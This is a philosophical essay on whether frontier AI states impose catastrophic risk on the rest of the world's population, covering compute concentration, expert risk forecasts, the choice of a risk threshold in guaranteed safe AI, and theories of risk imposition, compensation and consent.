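# Catastrophic AI risk as a burden imposed on the whole world by a few states

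## Who builds frontier AI, who is exposed to its dangers, and what a safety specification does

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. They write software, do research and operate computers on a user's behalf. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Many researchers think such a system could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it or because its developers lose control of it, and a large enough catastrophe would kill people everywhere. People in countries such as Nigeria and Indonesia would be exposed along with people in the United States and China, but they and their governments have little say in which systems the companies build or how much danger the companies accept.

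The mismatch matters for one AI safety proposal, under which developers would state mathematically the highest probability of catastrophe an AI system may carry, then prove that the system stays below it. Someone has to choose that number, which raises the question of whether people who would bear the risk without having agreed to it have a special claim on the choice. States have faced similar questions over fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests and over greenhouse gases. Scientists could measure fallout and can measure warming, but they can only estimate the danger from AI.

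### Where the computing power and the models are

A *frontier state* is a state where developers build the most powerful AI systems. The main frontier states at present are the United States and China. The people of all other states are the *outside population*, about 6.5 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or nearly four in five.

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, or compute, so the location of AI chips is a fair guide to who can build one. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research collection last updated in November 2026, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes. The remaining 18% is in other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 large installations, puts the shares at 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

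Ownership of AI compute is even more lopsided. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimated to be roughly a third of China's total compute.

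China looks stronger on models than on chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Epoch AI's staff pick the notable models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list is not complete, and it counts a small model the same as a huge one. When the writer Dror Poleg weighted the models in Epoch AI's database by training compute, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of the total as of August 2026. Taiwan's developers are not among the leading model builders, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

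### How large experts think the risk is

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasters often define it as the death of more than 10% of people alive, or about 820 million people today. *Extinction-level risk* is the probability that everyone dies or that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Both are examples of *tail risk*, a small probability of a very large loss. *Risk imposition* is raising the probability of harm to someone else, whether or not the harm occurs. For example, a driver who runs a red light imposes a risk on the people at the crossing even if he hits nobody.

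The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that collects and compares predictions, surveys a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe it as a way to get precise, falsifiable forecasts out of a debate full of bold claims. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 the panel took up catastrophe, with the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The event in question was a catastrophe related to AI in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. Respondents gave one set of answers for slow progress, a world in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and another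 for rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities were these:

| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030, so the estimate depends heavily on which row applies. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is only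 one benchmark, but it counts against planning on slow progress.

A median also doesn't show how far apart people are. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about AI to debate their views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the figures don't show how common either view is, only that informed people can hold either one.

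*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In this Delphi study, 272 experts from 37 countries answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, they read one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The study covered 24 risks, from fraud to AI with dangerous capabilities. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If governments and companies carried on as before, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the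 24 risks, and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but it was still at least 5% for all 24 risks.

Much of the gap between the 21.5% figure and the forecasting panel's 0.08% to 1% for 2030 comes from different definitions. The panel's threshold is about 800 times higher in lives, and no financial loss can meet it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a far smaller event, one that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 (the public gave 35%). The higher threshold is the relevant one for the claims of outside populations, because a loss of $100 billion could fall entirely on a frontier state.

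Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement about risk. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts clustered around "substantial" harm on average but disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do, and that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do. The sample was also geographically narrow. Of the 211 experts whose region the study lists, 167 came from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa, so much of the population outside the states building frontier AI had almost no part even in estimating the risk.

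The same experts rated, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. AI users and the affected public scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability to nearly every risk. For responsibility, the affected public scored only 2 or 3 on most risks, while developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators scored 4 or 5. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation, medicines and nuclear power have the same split, and that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability compensate for it there. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, says in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that risks at this level would be considered intolerable in nuclear power and aviation. These safeguards are mostly national, though, so people in Nairobi have no say in the standards set by a regulator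 in Washington or Beijing, which answers to its own government.

### If the sceptics are right

Some critics think the whole concern is misplaced. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to a public statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They argued that harm from people misusing AI was more likely than harm from a rogue system and would come sooner, and that inequality and the concentration of power were more urgent. They also thought most of the statement's signatories believed runaway AI was some way off because it required a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. If so, they reasoned, the nearer risks should get more weight. AI's progress since 2023 has made it harder to accept that runaway AI is some way off. Their other arguments are about priority and are compatible with a real risk of extinction.

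The implications for outside populations depend on how right the sceptics are. A catastrophe on the panel's definition kills at least 820 million people. If its probability were one in a billion, the expected toll at that minimum would be less than one life, and the argument would largely fail, since ordinary driving imposes a far higher expected toll on strangers without anyone asking their permission. The argument still applies at 0.08% by 2030, the smallest figure in the table, because the expected toll is then at least 650,000 lives. If the deaths fell evenly, about four in five would be outside the frontier states. The sceptical group's figure is higher, at 0.12%, although it concerns a worse event and a longer period.

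The objection from priority doesn't defeat the argument either, because a person can have a claim against a risk that isn't the most urgent one she faces. It does suggest, though, that outside populations, if they had a say, might use it to raise concerns other than extinction. Lazar and colleagues themselves ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating such systems at all, which is a question about consent.

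### Guaranteed safe AI and the choice of ε

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) begins with the limits of testing, which can reveal faults in an AI system but can't show that none remain. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver having to intervene, engineers can conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, so long as the roads and the other drivers stay the same. Nobody can run that kind of trial for a global catastrophe.

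Their alternative, guaranteed safe AI, is a family of approaches that aim to provide a quantitative guarantee using three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the verifier checks that the risk from each sequence stays below a set limit.

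The part of a specification that defines catastrophe and limits its probability is the *catastrophic-risk specification*. Its simplest form is one inequality:

P(catastrophe within time T, given deployment) ≤ ε

The left side is the probability, according to the world model, that a catastrophe happens within a period T after the developer deploys the system. The right side, ε (epsilon), is the *risk threshold*, the highest probability that the rule permits.

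Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.2% over ten years. That is enough for the developer to go ahead if ε is 1%, but not if ε is 0.1%. A better verifier couldn't determine which threshold is right, because that depends on how much risk people should have to accept, and the proof covers only what the system does. Nor could it determine the right T or the right definition of "catastrophe". At the same ε, a rule that counts a million deaths would let different systems through than a rule that counts only the loss of a tenth of humanity.

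A guarantee is also only as reliable as the world model behind it. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps, so a system that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million and n is 1,000, the possible shortfall is about 0.1%, enough by itself to use up an ε of 0.1%. Concerned and sceptical experts would therefore still disagree within the formal system, about the world model. The framework lets a verifier use several weighted models at once, but someone still has to set the weights.

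One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but it doesn't make the model any easier to build. Engineers already write formal specifications for robots that must avoid collisions, but formally defining harm for a general-purpose assistant is much harder, and the framework is still a research programme. Even so, ε can be chosen before the framework is ready. A regulator who relies on ordinary tests and expert judgment must also decide, perhaps without writing down a number, how much risk is too much.

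The 2024 definition requires a specification that "encodes societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation", but it leaves open who should deliberate. The people who pay for a bridge and cross it are obvious candidates to set its risk criteria, but if an AI system's failure could kill people on every continent, the group might be the voters of the state where the developer works, the people of all the frontier states, or everyone exposed. A British programme plans to set thresholds by deliberation, and pollsters have begun to ask the public how much risk it would accept, and both must first decide whom to ask.

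The case for outside populations therefore rests on three questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the next. The first is whether it is wrong to expose people to a risk of catastrophe, even if the catastrophe never comes. The second is whether, if it is wrong, people outside the frontier states have a claim that Americans and Chinese lack. Most residents of the frontier states have no say in the companies' decisions either, though they stand to gain more from the companies than outsiders do. A state can also reserve those gains for its own nationals. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but it could not have confined the danger to Americans in the same way. The third question is what a special claim for outsiders would change: the size of ε, the definition of catastrophe,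 or only who takes part in choosing them.

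## When exposing another person to a risk is wrong

Suppose a company releases an AI system that, for all anyone knew, might have killed everyone, and it harms no one. Anyone who thinks the company still wronged people has to explain why imposing the risk was itself wrong. One possible explanation is the number of deaths to expect on average. Another is that people have a right not to be endangered, and a third is that the company could not justify the release to each person it exposed. These explanations often lead to the same conclusions about everyday risks but to different ones about the risk of extinction.

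### Counting expected deaths

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to lift, with a family in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. He then asks whether a new AI model may carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is the toll multiplied by its probability:

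8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

That, he writes, is "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

Häggström gives the figure of 8,000 expected deaths serious weight but doesn't rest his case on it, because it comes from multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss. Pascal's wager has the same form, since it holds that if heaven is good enough, even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate is that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, which raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. On some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space colonies, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives an expected toll in the trillions. Häggström thinks crossing a street has a greater chance than that of starting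 a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, so anyone who took such calculations literally could never cross a street.

The usual reason for judging risks by averages is that averages come true in the long run. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year. But Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that this reasoning works only when there are many similar events, so that good and bad luck even out. It doesn't work for a nuclear war, which has no such series of events to offset it, or for human extinction, which can happen only once.

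These doubts matter less at the probabilities forecasters actually give, because even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is not minute. Hansson reports that proposed thresholds below which society need not worry about a lethal risk are usually one in 100,000 or one in a million, and rarely above one in 10,000. The sceptics' figure is twelve times one in 10,000. Hansson stresses that people's acceptance of such risks doesn't prove them acceptable, but the thresholds still allow a comparison without multiplying by billions.

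One could instead name the highest probability of extinction one would accept for the sake of AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this number the "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each release. If each of 35 new models carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be 0.98³⁵, or slightly under half.

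A more basic objection to expected value is that it adds up gains and losses without regard to whose they are. Hansson gives the example of a polluting Swedish factory that brings the country profits greater than the total damage to health, although the neighbours bear all the damage and receive little of the money. Under expected value, a large enough gain in California could likewise outweigh a danger to people in Lagos who gain nothing.

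### Whether a mere risk can violate a right

Rights are meant to prevent that kind of trade. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive, because every driver slightly raises a stranger's chance of being killed. Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off would avoid this result, but Nozick saw that traditional rights theories have no principle for saying which harms are too small to matter, since stealing a penny violates a right just as stealing a fortune does. Hansson finds no principle in them for saying which probabilities are too small either, and concludes that any cut-off would have to come from outside the theory.

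The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argues that a risk is not in itself a harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) describes his example of a toxin that makes 25% of exposed workers ill. If the toxin harms only workers with some hidden trait, each exposed worker was certain either to fall ill or to stay well, and the 25% reflects our ignorance of who has the trait. Perry still thinks people have an interest in not being exposed to risk, and that a right can protect that interest.

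Judith Jarvis Thomson tentatively proposed a stronger view, the "risk thesis", that people have a right against every imposition of risk. David McCarthy adopted it but denied that the right is absolute, so his view does not prohibit driving. Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it helps explain this position. Someone who takes a stranger's property to save a life infringes the owner's right but does not violate it, because the act is sufficiently justified.

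John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone is wrong because it reduces her freedom. He compares a risk to a trap near a path, which closes off a way she could otherwise safely go, whether or not she knows about it. Steigleder objects that the toxin closes off nothing for workers without the hidden trait. He adds that road works also force people to walk around holes, without violating their rights, so the danger must be what matters about a trap. The objection about the trait has less force when the risk is extinction, which would spare nobody. But if the AI system was harmless all along, it is hard to say which safe option it took away.

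Whether it is wrong to expose someone to a risk could depend on the actual facts or on the evidence available at the time. Thomson held that a person's duty depends on the facts. Oberdiek replies, according to a review of his work in Jotwell, that moral norms have to guide people with limited knowledge, so the test is what a reasonable person would think after taking care to find out. An example from Steigleder supports Oberdiek. Smith picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, points it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so Jones was never in danger, yet Smith clearly acted wrongly, even if Jones didn't notice. The same standard seems right for an AI company that cannot yet tell whether its model is dangerous, so a lucky outcome would not excuse releasing it.

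### Hansson's test and the outside population

A right against risk therefore needs exceptions, or nobody could drive. Hansson starts from a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it, and considers what could override it. He first considers any benefit greater than the risk, but that would let one person's gain justify another's danger. Requiring a greater benefit to the exposed person would rule out all driving, since a stranger's driving does nothing for her. She does benefit, however, from a system in which everyone may drive. The same reasoning covers exchanges of different kinds of risk. She may live beside a factory whose product she never uses while relying on goods from a factory beside someone else's home.

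A system can work to everyone's advantage and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society whose lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore allows others to expose a person to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

For a farmer in Nigeria, the first question in the test is whether frontier AI works to her advantage. It could if it led to better medicines and crops, which might reduce her family's chance of an early death by more than the sceptics' 0.12%. This is plausible in a country with high child mortality. But the comparison should include slower or safer ways to get the same medicines, because if she could get the benefit without the danger, it is hard to call the danger part of a system that serves her.

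Fairness is harder to establish. Drivers impose similar risks on one another under the same traffic laws, but the farmer cannot impose a comparable risk on Californians and has no say in the rules that govern their companies. Her country may endanger Americans in other ways, such as through disease outbreaks, but nobody has shown that the dangers balance. Steigleder doubts that anyone can check such a balance even within a single society. The farmer also has no secure share of the benefits, since the US government can cut off foreigners' access to a model, as it has already done. Her exposure therefore fails Hansson's test under present arrangements. Firm guarantees of access and a share in the gains could change that, provided the danger was small enough for her to benefit overall.

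Steigleder would reach a similar result with a different argument. He permits driving because a careful driver can control the danger, but by default he prohibits any risk that could harm a great many people at once, even if it seems controllable. He makes exceptions for consent, for the protection of more important rights, and for cases in which only the risky activity can prevent greater dangers. The last exception could cover an AI system that protected humanity from pandemics, but it requires society to act as an insurer and help those whom the risk eventually harms.

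### Why compensation fails after extinction

Nozick considered whether society should forbid risky acts, permit them if the actor compensates anyone harmed, or permit them if the actor compensates everyone put at risk. Compensating only those harmed suits most accidents. In Steigleder's example, a woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she can buy a replacement, but not if she couldn't afford one or the book is an irreplaceable signed copy.

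A global catastrophe fails on both counts. Money cannot replace a life, and no company could pay for so many. Even at $100,000 per life, a low figure, compensation for 820 million deaths would come to $82 trillion. A company can lose only what it owns, so if a disaster would already bankrupt it, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further financial reason to avoid one ten times as large. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue, pay or hear the case, so a company's expected liability for causing it is zero, however likely it is.

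The remaining option is to charge for the risk in advance. McCarthy has suggested that existing liability practices can be read as resting on a norm that people are liable for imposing risk itself. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend this idea against the objection that it conflicts with central features of negligence law. At $1 million per life, a developer would owe one dollar to each person alive for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, or $8 billion in total. For a 0.12% risk, it would owe each person $1,200, for a total of $9.6 trillion, which no developer could pay.

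Governments could get part of the same effect by requiring insurance before release. An insurer that would have to pay for a cyberattack or an epidemic has reason to inspect the system, charge more for dangerous designs and refuse to cover the worst. Precautions against those events might also make extinction less likely. But an insurer will never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it has no commercial reason to charge for that risk. A government would have to add the charge itself, and could send some of the money to outside populations before any catastrophe. This would make dangerous systems more expensive, but imposing the risk could still be wrong, because a person who receives one dollar for a risk she never agreed to has not given up her right against it.

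### Justifying a risk to each person

The contractualist philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on her own behalf, so many people's small complaints can't combine to outweigh one person's serious one. In one of his cases, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering terrible electric shocks, and the only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. On this view, the station must free him, however many millions of viewers the interruption would annoy.

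When an act imposes a risk, it is unclear which complaint to consider. An *ex ante* contractualist looks at each person's prospects before the act, so a small chance of death gives that person only a small complaint. An *ex post* contractualist considers the complaint of whoever ends up worst off. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Judged *ex post*, the second vaccine is wrong, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick still chooses the second vaccine. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child's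 expected value is 9.99 with the second vaccine and 8 with the first. Whatever happens, the doctor can tell every family that she did what was best for their child on the evidence she had.

Scanlon took the *ex post* view but has since abandoned it, crediting Frick. Rüger still holds it. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. A bystander must choose between a shot that kills the person in the weak box and 25 shots that leave the others slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on the same scale. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the weak box, on both views he should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are better with the fatal shot (about 9.62 against 9.52), so Frick would have to allow it. It is hard to believe that the killing becomes permissible because the bystander can't see who is in the weak box.

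*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another objection to the *ex ante* view, which is that it cannot explain why victims of risky but useful practices should be compensated. If a practice was justifiable to everyone beforehand, it is not obvious what someone it harms can still demand.

Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, looks for a way to permit some risks of harms that nobody may inflict directly. One principle he considers judges an act partly by the aims it is consistent with, whatever the person actually intends. A driver can reach her destination without hurting anybody, so her trip is consistent with the aim of keeping everyone safe. Rahul Kumar applies contractualism to people not yet born. Erman and Möller (2018), in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, summarise his argument that a community wrongs people who will live centuries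 later if it adopts a slightly more profitable energy policy that puts them in danger of radiation, even if no leak ever occurs. His reasoning would support a complaint against a reckless AI release that turned out well.

### 8,000 certain deaths or a one-in-a-million chance of extinction

Two imaginary hazards illustrate how these theories differ. One is certain to kill 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, chosen at random. The other will probably kill nobody but might kill everyone.

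| | Certain hazard | All-or-nothing hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | 100% | 1 in a million |
| Deaths if anyone dies | 8,000 | 8 billion |

Someone who counts expected deaths will see no difference between the hazards. Frick's view doesn't distinguish them either, because each person's prospects are the same under both. A charge based on each person's risk would also be the same, although only the certain hazard leaves survivors who could compensate the victims' families.

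An *ex post* contractualist does see a difference and, perhaps surprisingly, objects more strongly to the certain hazard, which is sure to produce someone with a complaint against death. With the all-or-nothing hazard, even the worst-off person has only a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and so a very weak complaint. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, shows this with a gas that has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. He argues that *ex post* contractualists can object that the gas is expected to kill one person only if they add up 40 million tiny complaints. But then they would also have to add up the complaints of the football viewers. *Ex post* contractualism, though designed to take victims seriously, is therefore lenient about extinction. Lenman's principle about aims also seems to favour the all-or-nothing hazard, because only that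 hazard is consistent with the aim that nobody dies.

The philosopher Victor Tadros would also prefer a possible disaster to a certain one in some cases. Given a choice between an act sure to kill one person and an act with the same expected toll that might kill nobody or two people, he chooses the second because he thinks there is special reason to avoid definite harm. Steuwer replies that a second death is as bad for the person who dies as the first. For Steuwer, the choice depends on whether the victims of the certain hazard are already determined. If a genetic trait has already doomed 8,000 people, each of them can object to certain death, even though nobody knows who they are. If the victims will be selected truly at random, nobody is yet certain to die, and everyone has the same small complaint under either hazard.

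Economists have approached the problem through the number of deaths. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a preference for spreading risk evenly conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. His proof assumes that people's risks are independent, but in the case of extinction everyone dies together or nobody does. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend the analysis to connected risks. They prove that, for two people with fixed individual risks, a closer connection between those risks makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic without changing the expected number.

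One simple way to express catastrophe aversion is to measure an event's badness by the square of its death toll. The certain hazard then scores 8,000², or 64 million. The all-or-nothing hazard scores one-millionth of (8 billion)², or 64 trillion, which makes it a million times worse. Squaring is arbitrary, but any measure on which each further death counts for more than the one before gives the same ranking. In a survey reported in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, most people preferred the certain loss of one unidentified life to giving each of N people an independent 1/N risk of death. This suggests that catastrophe aversion is common, but it doesn't show that the attitude is correct.

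In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), the economist Fleurbaey argues that if everyone will share the same fate, the population is like one person taking a gamble, and an evaluator should respect that person's expected utility. If the victims will be a minority, the evaluator should also count the inequality between them and the survivors. Fleurbaey does this by replacing each unequal outcome with the equal level of well-being that would be just as good. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that life is worth 1 and death 0, and that the evaluator averages the square roots of everyone's well-being and squares the result. The first hazard then scores (0.999999)², or about 0.999998, and the second scores 0.999999. The first falls about twice as far short of 1 because its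 whole loss falls on 8,000 people.

Fleurbaey suspects that people fear shared catastrophes mainly because such events threaten later generations. His model sets that worry aside by assuming a fixed population that includes everyone relevant, but that assumption fails for extinction. The certain hazard leaves almost 8 billion people who can have descendants, while the all-or-nothing hazard, if it strikes, leaves none. That is a good reason to judge the all-or-nothing hazard worse, but contractualists cannot easily use it, because people who never exist cannot object to anything, unlike Kumar's future people, who will exist and can object to the danger they inherit. The case for a stricter limit on extinction than on other risks with the same expected toll therefore depends partly on the value of humanity's future, not only on what AI companies owe each person alive.

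## Whether the people of the world could consent

Someone who has agreed to a risk has little ground to complain about it, so consent would answer many of the objections to releasing a dangerous AI system. Medicine is a natural place to start, because doctors routinely ask patients to accept serious risks and the field has detailed rules for what counts as agreement. But those rules suit a decision about one person's body much better than a decision that exposes everyone to risk.

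### From one patient to eight billion people

Under the rules described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient's consent is valid if the doctor has disclosed the relevant facts and the patient understands them, is able to decide, and agrees voluntarily. The patient may also refuse, for good reasons or bad. A Jehovah's Witness can turn down a blood transfusion that all her doctors recommend, and a volunteer in a drug trial can leave at any time.

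Disclosing a global risk is difficult but not hopeless. An AI company can't tell people the probability of catastrophe, because nobody knows it, but it could be open about that ignorance. Patients can validly consent to early trials of drugs whose side effects are still unknown, as long as the doctors hide nothing.

The understanding that consent requires is harder to achieve. Even volunteers in clinical trials who have signed a consent form often misjudge statistical risks or assume that the trial exists for their own benefit. An AI company would have to explain the risk of losing control of AI to 8.2 billion people, some of whom have never used a computer. Some philosophers think a fair opportunity to understand is enough, but most people in the world haven't had that opportunity.

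An individual right to refuse does not work when one act exposes everyone. A patient who refuses surgery avoids the operation and leaves other patients free to have it. A person who refuses a global risk either stops the act for everyone or remains exposed to it. If her refusal would not stop the act, her agreement means little too, because the act would have gone ahead without it.

Hansson would let others expose a person to risk only within a fair system that works to her advantage. As Häggström reports, Hansson sees a dilemma in asking for everyone's consent. Giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people and stop the technological progress behind much of the world's wealth. Even if only one person in a billion objected to a project, eight people could block what everybody else wanted. But Hansson thinks anything less than a veto should not be called informed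 consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

A veto limited to projects that might kill everyone would avoid part of the dilemma, since it wouldn't apply to railways or dams. It would still let one person block an AI system that could prevent a pandemic. Someone who fears pandemics more than AI might also ask why nobody asked for her consent to the delay. One answer is that withholding the system doesn't endanger her in the way that releasing it endangers others. This answer relies on a moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it, which people who judge acts only by their outcomes reject.

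Medicine does not require individual consent for measures that affect whole populations. Similarly, governments change traffic rules without asking each citizen, even when the change will alter the number of deaths. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent grows with the risk, impact and controversy of an intervention, and is greater when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and little supervision. All of these conditions apply to a company that profits from releasing a model and largely judges the danger for itself, so the reasons for wanting consent are unusually strong, even though asking each person, as medicine usually does, cannot work here.

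### Reading consent into what people do

Häggström thinks the closest analogy in the literature may be geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate to counter global warming. One method would put sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. A single state might be able to do this, and nobody on Earth could opt out. The analogy is imperfect because governments would use geoengineering against an existing danger, whereas AI companies create the danger themselves.

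In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Wong says that consent in such a case could make a decision legitimate, or could justify a risk to the particular person who has to bear it. He concentrates on legitimacy and finds serious difficulties with explicit, implied and hypothetical consent. He argues that people's preferences among the three depend on their wider political ideals. For example, someone who believes in participatory democracy will want everybody to be asked, while someone content with elected representatives may accept less.

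Implied, or tacit, consent is agreement inferred from behaviour. A patient who holds out her arm for a needle has agreed to a blood test without saying so, because everyone knows what the gesture means. No such convention makes asking a chatbot for a recipe an acceptance of a risk of extinction, so using AI products does not imply consent to the risks of the industry that makes them. Wong adds that inferring consent from the use of products assumes that different risks are comparable and that people's market choices show what they would accept elsewhere. Experts who decided which risks were comparable would in effect be consenting for everyone else.

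The strongest objection is that someone who has never used AI bears the same risk of global catastrophe as its heaviest user. Rousseau thought that citizens consent to a state's laws by living in its territory, which is more plausible when they can leave. Nobody can escape a global catastrophe by moving, and a farmer in Nigeria doesn't live under the laws that govern Californian companies.

### What a reasonable person would accept

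Doctors may give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion if she will die without it, and it seems to matter that she would have agreed had she been awake. A company could similarly argue that any reasonable person would accept a small risk of catastrophe in return for cures and prosperity.

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) sets out two objections to appeals to hypothetical consent. The first is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, just as a runner doesn't get the medal because she would have won under other conditions. The second is that hypothetical consent seems redundant. A patient would have agreed to treatment because she wants to live, but her wish to live is already a reason to treat her, so the permission rests on that reason and not on her hypothetical consent. The second objection also applies to Scanlon's test,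 where people's grounds for rejecting a principle seem to matter more than their imagined agreement.

Enoch's own view is more favourable to hypothetical consent. He distinguishes two things people value about autonomy, which he calls nonalienation (living in keeping with one's deepest commitments) and sovereignty (having the final say over certain matters). He thinks hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. On this view it can still support the transfusion, because nobody can ask the patient what she wants. But the farmer in Nigeria can be asked, and a company that assumes her answer makes the decision for her.

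The assumption may also be wrong. Wong points out that people hold incompatible but reasonable views of a good life and a good society, so they may not all give the same answer. One person may think that ending most diseases is worth a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, while another may think that a world in which machines do most of the work isn't worth any risk.

### Consent through governments

States make commitments for their citizens all the time. In *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (2018), Horton, Reynolds and colleagues use this fact to answer critics who call solar geoengineering undemocratic because nobody can opt out. They argue that no democracy lets its citizens opt out of individual policies. If a factory owner could opt out of a pollution rule, for example, the pollution would continue. In their view, founding a democratic state requires consent, but citizens should then obey its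 laws, provided that the state makes them democratically and protects basic rights. They apply the same argument to global institutions, to the extent that those institutions reflect democratic values.

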